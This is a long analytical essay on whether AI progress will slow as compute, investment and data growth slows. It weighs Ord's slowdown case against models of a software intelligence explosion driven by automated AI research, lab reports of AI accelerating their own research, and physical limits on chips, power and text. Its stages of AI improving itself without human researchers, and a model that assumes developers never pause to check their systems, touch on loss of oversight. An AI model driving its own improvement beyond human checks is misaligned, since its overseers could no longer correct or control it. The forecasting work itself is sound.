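If the boost from compute halves and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the 30% slowdown calculated above would reduce the Epoch Capabilities Index's annual rise from 14 points to about 10. A rise of 10 points or less across several developers' models would support Ord's view, while another year at 14 would count against it. A single large release could distort the figure, so the trend across many models matters more than the best score at the end of the year.

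Evaluators could test this more directly by measuring the longest task that an agent completes for, say, a tenth of what a person would charge. If that length grows as fast as METR's headline horizon, higher spending per task is not driving the trend. If the headline horizon grows much faster, Ord is right that part of the progress comes from spending that can't keep rising. Epoch AI's reply would be weaker if the prices of older capabilities fell by much less than 5x a year.

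A developer could also publish a chart of how performance rises with reinforcement learning at frontier scale, with numbers on the compute axis. A slope twice as steep as o1's would undermine the 10,000x estimate. Large gains on work without checkable answers, such as running a business, would suggest that reinforcement learning carries over to other skills better than Ord expects.

Steady progress on the index would be harder to interpret if it came from a new method or from AI systems that speed up research. Ord claims only that the present ways of using compute are running out, and he allows for new ones. Steady progress from either source would make his forecast of a slowdown wrong, but his account of reinforcement learning and inference could still be right.

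## The view that automated research outruns the slowdown

Ord's forecast of a slowdown would be wrong if AI systems took over enough of the research. In most of the calculations so far, research input grows only as fast as developers can hire staff and buy chips. When AI does part of the research, the input also grows as AI improves, and the research improves AI further. Some forecasters expect this feedback to outweigh slower growth in compute, money and hiring.

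### How much help would cancel the slowdown

In the running example, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year until the growth of training compute falls from 4x to 1.5x a year. After that, compute contributes only 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, so algorithms would have to contribute 0.90 to maintain the original growth rate. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year contributes 0.48, so automation would have to make it about 1.9 times as fast. If scarce compute would otherwise slow algorithmic progress to 1.38x a year, automation would have to make it about 6.5 times as fast. Both speedups are far short of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster, so automated research could cancel the slowdown without causing one.

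However, AI's help with research has to keep growing. In Jones's equation, a one-time increase in research input speeds up progress only for a while, because each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find. With Whitfill and colleagues' values, effective research labour would have to grow 5.4x a year to make up for a halving of compute growth. If a developer doubles its staff every year, each researcher's productivity would have to grow 2.7x a year. A fourfold gain in productivity would cover about 17 months of that growth.

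### When progress accelerates without more compute

Suppose that compute stays fixed and that AI does all the research. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. When S doubles, twice as many AI researchers work on the next improvement. If their labour is the only research input, it can be replaced by S in Jones's equation:

(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × S^(−β) × S^λ = θ × S^(λ−β).

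The growth rate rises with S if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, so growth accelerates if each doubling of total research yields more than one doubling of software. If experiments also need compute, which is fixed here, labour counts only with a weight α below 1, and r becomes αλ/β.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers. In one case each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes 1.5 times as many:

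| AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising 1.5x | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, where r is about 0.6, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. In the second, where r is about 1.7, the workforce grows faster and progress accelerates. Taken literally, the second sequence reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, but physical limits would stop it before then.

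Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software then improves about 30-fold within a year. Forethought compares this very roughly to the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems from all sources, including hardware. A feedback loop that eventually fades could therefore offset a compute slowdown for a year or so.

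### Forethought's estimates

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. In related fields, its central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures come from periods when compute was growing. Eth and Davidson adjusted for fixed hardware and for improvements that efficiency measures miss, and settled on a range of about 0.5 to 2.

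Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the image-recognition figure step by step:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
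| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and estimate about a 60% chance that progress at first accelerates with compute fixed. The median is close enough to 1 that a single adjustment can reverse the answer. They double their estimate to account for more capable AI, based partly on small machine-learning experiments and partly on studies of human productivity. Without this doubling, the final estimate would be 0.6. Whitfill and colleagues' values for λ/β (0.95) and the weight of labour (0.67) also give an r of about 0.6 if only efficiency counts, and about 1.3 with the same doubling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

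Full automation would immediately speed up software progress, before any further acceleration. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900, but progress speeds up much less because compute for experiments stays the same. Another team surveyed five AI researchers, whose estimates imply a 10x speed-up when they were asked directly and 28x when they were asked about each source of the speed-up separately. A simple economic model gives 15x. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8x and a range of 2x to 32x, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

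In the running example, even a 2x speed-up would raise the contribution of algorithms to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year. With another 0.18 from compute, progress would be slightly faster than before the slowdown. With an 8x speed-up, it would be more than three times as fast as before the slowdown. If these estimates are roughly right, the slowdown matters mostly before AI has fully automated research, so a forecast of when AGI arrives depends heavily on how much partial automation helps.

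Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements, with compute held fixed, compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they compress more than ten. They estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after the first full automation before reaching its limits, and call this a massive uncertainty. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and in it they assume that developers never pause to check what their systems are doing.

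Outside forecasters were more cautious about the near future. In an August 2025 METR pilot study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. These figures are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's, which assume that AI has already automated research.

Long training runs could also break the feedback loop, because a better algorithm may need months of training before it yields a better AI researcher. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to save time. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. They expect long training runs to delay an acceleration without preventing it, though they consider the question open.

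### How the AI Futures Model works

Forethought's reports start from full automation. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also covers the years before it, when slower growth in compute and hiring coincides with partial automation. The forecasters estimate how much a leading developer's compute and human workforce grow each year. Because experiment compute and research labour together determine how fast software improves, a slowdown in compute slows progress through its effect on research as well as on training.

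The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff. By definition, automated coders working without people, and using no more than 5% of the developer's compute, would be as productive as today's human coders working without AI. As AI approaches this level, it adds more coding labour, which lets researchers run experiments sooner. The returns to this labour diminish because each experiment still needs compute.

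In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing promising directions, designing experiments and learning from their results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up progress even when compute is scarce. The stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI software research. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The model converts research skill very roughly into general capability, so its later dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks are less reliable than its dates for coding.

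Many of the values in the model are intuitive guesses. The forecasters run it many times with different values and then adjust the result for what they think it leaves out. In December 2025, this gave:

| Forecast | Model output | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median date for an automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo: median date for an automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
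| Kokotajlo: median date for full automation of AI research | 2030 | 2031 |
| Lifland: chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: chance of superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland moved his date for the automated coder later mainly because the model might contain mistakes and data might run short. He made the steps after it faster because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. He is very uncertain about the date, giving a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085.

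Lifland's Q1 2026 median for the automated coder is mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's is mid-2028, both about two years earlier than these judgements. Kokotajlo said AI revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and 80,000 Hours has since reported growth of 5.5x so far this year.

### What the expected slowdown costs

A comparison with the same group's earlier model, made for the scenario *AI 2027*, shows how much the slowdown matters. With median values, the new model puts a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in December 2031. The old model had put it in January 2027 in its faster variant. The forecasters attribute the five-year difference to four changes:

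| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The lower estimate of AI's help during partial automation therefore added twice as much time to the forecast as slower growth in the inputs did. The estimate fell partly because the new model corrects an error. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research work, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The new model accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the benefit of any fixed amount of help fades.

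Slower input growth and automated research also affect each other. If slower input growth delays an automated coder by a year, it also delays the coder's help with later research. If AI automates coding before compute growth slows, it can help find algorithms that need less compute.

### Whether research taste can sustain an acceleration

Once AI can do all the coding a developer needs, further improvements in coding add little, because experiments have to wait for compute. The forecasters therefore ask whether better research taste alone could sustain acceleration. They combine three estimates: how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than typical ones, how fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second is the hardest to know in advance, and they estimate it from how quickly AI has moved from weak to strong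 human performance on other measures.

With Lifland's median values, taste alone does not produce accelerating progress, because each doubling of research uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up research) takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations each doubling is faster than the last, and in 17% each takes less than about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the first four take 32 months in the median case and 15 months if each takes 70% as long as the one before.

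These calculations leave out further growth in compute and improvements in coding, which the full model includes, so progress can be faster than the taste-only figures imply. The figures still suggest that better taste probably couldn't sustain an acceleration without other inputs, and a slowdown in compute would reduce what those inputs contribute. Forethought gives better odds of acceleration at fixed compute, about 60%, but counts every kind of software improvement. Both estimates are close to even and rest on guesses about how quickly AI will become a better researcher.

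### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from AI companies. Anthropic says its systems did 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with people giving only general direction, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims appear in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, senior figures at both companies and others about automated AI research.

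If AI took over tasks that had filled 26% of researchers' time, and the researchers moved to the remaining tasks, each of those would get about 1.35 times as much human labour. Research could speed up by more than that if AI did much more work on its tasks than people had, or by less if the remaining work depended on scarce compute.

OpenAI has also published figures on how heavily its researchers use AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July statement that the share of research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That would pay for five hours of a software engineer's work at the $120 an hour Ord uses. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents useful, but they measure research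 inputs rather than output.

Measures of output are harder to interpret, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is more direct evidence about research taste, although it too comes from a company testing its own product.

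Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Both figures are self-reported, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that the programmers had overestimated how much the tools helped.

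METR's study of Anthropic's research goes further and examines whether AI has sped up progress itself. According to The Indian Express, the study found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. As quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. The study relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so outsiders can't easily check it.

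If AI caused 80% of that rise, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. In the running example, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to supply all of that gain. That is more than the 1.9x needed to cancel the slowdown if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute, but much less than the 6.5x needed if it does. Even on this fairly favourable evidence, present automation would more than cancel the slowdown only if researchers could keep finding better algorithms without much more compute.

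The public version of the index has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, so the acceleration, if real, has not yet appeared across the industry. It may be confined to Anthropic, or it may partly reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals. After Mythos appeared, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration led by Anthropic was possible, but that it was too early to confirm one.

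### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15% threshold for self-sustaining progress from three quantities whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they take to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about 3x a year. The second is about 6.5, the number of points that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 has added to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the gain in research effort from one more index point, which would then have to exceed about 15%. At 15%, each point would raise effort enough to add roughly one more point, and so on without fading. At their estimate of 9% for recent years, one point leads to about 0.6 of another, then 0.35, and the effect dies out.

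The 9% rests on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. METR's survey gives much lower figures over the same 16-point rise in the index:

| Productivity gain | Gain per index point | How much stronger the feedback would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (METR's survey, low end) | 2% | about 7x |
| 2x (METR's survey, high end) | 4% | about 3.5x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | about 1.7x |

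In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. This range overlaps with the result from METR's survey, so much of the difference between his conclusion and the 1.7x may come from how much one trusts the laboratories' own reports. Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of research. He also expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

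The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic progress is 10x a year instead of 3x. If research effort still grew 3x a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The feedback would then sustain itself if the 9% figure were right, but not under METR's survey figures. But research effort may now be growing much faster than 3x a year, because OpenAI uses so much more compute for coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again. Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration in a METR note as very loose and a first draft.

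Most people who doubt that the acceleration will last expect returns to fall as AI uses up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Software that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could therefore speed up for a while and then slow down.

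Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite, according to Noahpinion. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in a few years, and where persistence uncovers many easy gains. The comparison is more convincing for research with quick, clear tests, such as making a program run faster, than for research where testing an idea requires a large training run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem but seldom succeed at complex debugging.

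Automated research could also produce AI that is extremely good at improving algorithms long before it produces AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve faster at such narrow skills in the near term than at all kinds of work, because it can practise most easily on tasks with quick, reliable checks. Better algorithms might help with other work, for instance by letting AI learn from fewer examples. If they did not, AI research could speed up while AI remained worse than people at work such as running a business, and a slowdown in compute and data could still delay AGI.

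## How long compute, money and data can keep growing

All four views depend on how long developers can keep multiplying their inputs. Forecasters often quote a single growth rate for compute, but by "compute" they may mean the amount used in the largest training run, one company's total, the part that company uses for research, or the world's supply of AI chips. These quantities grow at different rates and will probably slow at different times.

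### Four growth rates

OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, so OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x a year. The best evidence for 2026 is spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Compute grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more computing power every year.

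| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5x (range 4x to 6x) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4x | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| OpenAI's research compute | about 3.3x | 2018 to 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | about 2.5x | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

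The last figure measures the chips sold each quarter. The world's total stock of AI compute grew faster, about 3x in 2025, because recent sales were large compared with the stock that existed before the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

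Training runs have grown faster than the chip supply because each new run has used a larger share of it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute. If training compute kept growing 5x a year and installed compute 2.5x, that share would double every year for runs of the same length. In a little over two years, one run would need 12.5% of the world's AI compute, about the share OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025. Training runs therefore can't grow much faster than their developers' total compute for long.

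The leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a few more years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Starting from 20%, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

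Growth in research compute could slow sooner, because paying customers compete for the same chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A developer that uses more of its chips to serve customers has fewer for experiments now, although the revenue helps it buy more later.

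### When the limits bind

| Limit | When it is likely to bind |
|---|---|
| Memory for AI chips | already, and probably through 2027 |
| Length of training runs | around 2027 |
| Most advanced chip factories | late 2027 to 2029 |
| Money | 2028 to 2030, unless AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars |
| Power | around 2030 |
| Research staff | early 2030s |

**Training time.** Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that lasts L years and must end on a given date uses the technology available when it starts, so its effective compute is proportional to

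L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, g is ln(4.05), or 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If longer runs account for 1.4x of the fivefold annual growth in training compute, growth will fall to about 3.6x a year once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit on run length. If algorithms improved 10x a year, the best run length would be 4.6 months. By speeding up this progress, automated research could lead developers to train for less time.

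**Money.** Revenue has so far grown about as fast as spending on compute. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. It nearly doubled in the first quarter and took about four months to double again, though they warn against taking such calculations literally. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years, so either growth must slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy.

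Spending will reach a limit sooner. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the five largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than the cash generated by their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leading developers have taken most of the available chips, increasing compute 4x a year would require investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030.

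If spending stops growing, compute can still grow as chips get cheaper. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov estimates that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing 3.55x a year and their cost 2.35x. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers out of reach without a transformative commercial success. With constant spending, compute would grow only 1.4x a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expects between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years. A commenter on his post expects 1.56x, because chip factories would still expand and profit margins would shrink, which would reduce the 22 years to 17.

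Borrowing does not yet limit the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing infrastructure for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the programme. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits when developers use more of these chips, covers part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Revenue was growing very fast during this period, and lenders could become more cautious if that growth slowed.

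**Chip factories and memory.** Estimates of AI's share of advanced chip production differ widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips accounted for about 11% of advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, whereas 80,000 Hours puts AI's share of TSMC's most advanced capacity at around half in October 2026. The first figure includes older processes that phones and computers also use, and AI chips are now moving to a newer process.

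If chips improve 1.35x a year, compute growth of 2.5x a year requires about 1.85x as many wafers each year. At that rate, AI would use all wafer capacity by late 2027 if it started from half, or by mid-2029 if it started from 11% in 2025. New factories would push both dates back.

Other components have been scarcer. In late 2024 and early 2025, the main bottleneck was advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, then became the bottleneck. The four designers used nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers. The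 packaging shortage eased within about a year, but a shortage of advanced wafers would probably last longer because factories take longer to build.

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would grow from 1.1 GW to more than 6 GW in about two years. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a 2030 training run with 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 would need roughly that much power. The Llama run used 27 MW, and the larger run would need only about 200 times as much, because more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and a longer run would together cut the power needed by a factor of about 24. Developers could also spread a run across several sites. Power is therefore more likely to limit growth around 2030 than in the next two years, though a project that can't get a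 grid connection can be delayed much sooner.

**Staff.** Salaries are small compared with spending on chips. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or almost $7 million for each of its 7,400 employees. In the early 2030s, it would have more trouble finding enough capable researchers, as Todd expects, than paying them.

### The forecasts to 2030, two years later

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. The estimate came from working out how large a run each constraint would allow:

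| Constraint | Largest feasible training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, using several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last constraint exists because training steps must happen in order, and each takes some minimum time. More chips let a model process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point, adding data to a step does little to improve the model.

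*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models available when it was published, and that the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Both reports mainly assessed what would be feasible, and both said the outcome would depend on investors' willingness to pay.

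Investors have been more willing to invest than the reports assumed. *AI in 2030* projected that developers' revenue would keep tripling annually, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025 and has grown even faster in 2026. The report also projected that installed AI computing power would grow 2.3x a year, which is slower than its 3x growth in 2025 and slower than chip sales are growing now. The 2024 report projected that power would become the tightest constraint, followed by chips, but so far the clearest shortages have come from chip components.

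It is harder to tell whether training runs are on course, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' runs since early 2025. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, a 400th of the 2030 figure of 2 × 10²⁹. If training compute grew 5x a year from there, developers would reach the 2030 figure in spring 2029, or in mid-2030 if growth fell to 2.5x a year in mid-2027. Developers are clearly buying the chips for such runs, but outsiders can't see how large a share goes to any one model.

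### Lead times

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow before developers reached the physical limits. They reasoned that investors don't know whether much larger AI systems will pay off, so they would rather increase spending in stages and check the returns from each before deciding on the next. They added that larger stages take longer to build, so investors wait longer for the results.

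| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

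Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The delays add up to five years even though the increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two factors of ten. Each 2.2x increase is about a third of an order of magnitude, so it takes four months longer than the one before. The first five increases take 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 extra months, a total of 60 months. By the fifth, compute measured in dollars would be growing only about 1.3x a year.

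Edelman and Ho are confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Investors might also learn to judge a future system's value from benchmarks before it is finished. The article is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its projection adds a year per tenfold increase, but its discussion of doubts compares eight months with four. By the calculation above, the trillion-dollar date would be early 2034 with eight months and mid-2032 with four.

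Spending plans have since moved ahead of the projection. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, an increase of 3x instead of the projected 2.2x. It has also forecast that its capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. A typical 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so 12 GW would cost about $460 billion and a trillion dollars would buy 26 GW. If OpenAI had 12 GW at the end of 2027, its capacity would need to grow only 1.3x a year to reach 26 GW by the end of 2030. Anthropic has also made large commitments, as reported in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, though such deals usually run for years.

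Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. Much of the lending for Anthropic's data centres came before its revenue surged in 2026. The surge then gave investors a signal of demand long before the largest projects were finished.

Still, these plans don't refute the argument, because developers have yet to build most of the capacity, and the longest lead times in the table are for new chip factories, which AI companies have not needed so far. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre, with more than 1.5 GW, to take four to five years. OpenAI's projections also show growth slowing. In July 2026 it expected to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending starts at $50 billion, spending grows by an average of just under 1.6x a year, to about $300 billion in 2030. With chips getting 1.35x cheaper each year, compute would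 grow about 2.1x a year. This is a marked slowdown from 4x, but milder than the fall to 1.5x in the running example. Growth would also be faster than OpenAI projected in 2025, in the plans Whitfill and colleagues used for their forecast.

### Data

A developer with enough chips also needs something to train on. The amount of text needed can be estimated from two rules. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of text. For a given amount of compute, there is also a best ratio of tokens to parameters. If C is training compute and r is that ratio, the best number of tokens is

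D = √(C × r / 6).

Data requirements therefore grow with the square root of compute. When training compute grows 5x a year, a developer needs 2.2x as much text each year. If compute growth falls to 1.5x a year, the developer needs only 1.2x as much. A compute slowdown would make a shortage of text less urgent, so forecasters should not simply add the two delays together.

Nesov argues that text will nevertheless run out sooner than the usual estimates imply, because of a change in how developers build models. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing each token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. This gives better results for the same compute, but it needs more text for each active parameter. The measurements he cites put the increase at about 3x when one parameter in eight is active and 6x when one in 32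 is. The best ratio for dense models was about 20 tokens per parameter in an influential early study and 40 for the largest Llama 3 model. Starting from 40, the formula gives:

| Training run | Dense model | One parameter in 8 active | One in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (possible in 2026) | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (possible in 2028) | 580 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

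The largest training sets that developers had disclosed when Nesov wrote contained 36–40 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that all high-quality text amounts to about 300 trillion. Developers can stretch this supply by training on the same text several times. In an experiment Nesov cites, using text up to about five times worked almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens give 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 sparse model needs. Even with a training set of 100 trillion tokens, the 2028 model would need 14 passes.

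Both calculations extend results well beyond the scale at which researchers obtained them. A commenter on Nesov's post notes that the repetition experiment used less than a trillion tokens. Very large collections already cover most things many times over, so repeating them may help less. However, a developer short of text can depart from the best ratio. It can train a larger or less sparse model on the text it has and accept a somewhat worse result for the same compute.

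Epoch AI's 2024 estimate is more optimistic because it includes images, audio and video. Epoch AI thought these could triple the available data and that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The sparse model of 2028 falls near the low end of that range. The number of tokens in video is much more certain than how much a model can learn from it about law or software.

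Developers can also have models generate their own training data through reinforcement learning. This requires problems whose solutions can be reliably checked, or a training environment such as a simulated computer where an agent can attempt tasks, but people don't have to write out the solutions. *AI in 2030* argues that human-written data could therefore grow much more slowly while training compute keeps growing. Moving half of a training run's compute to reinforcement learning would also reduce the text the run needs by about 30%.

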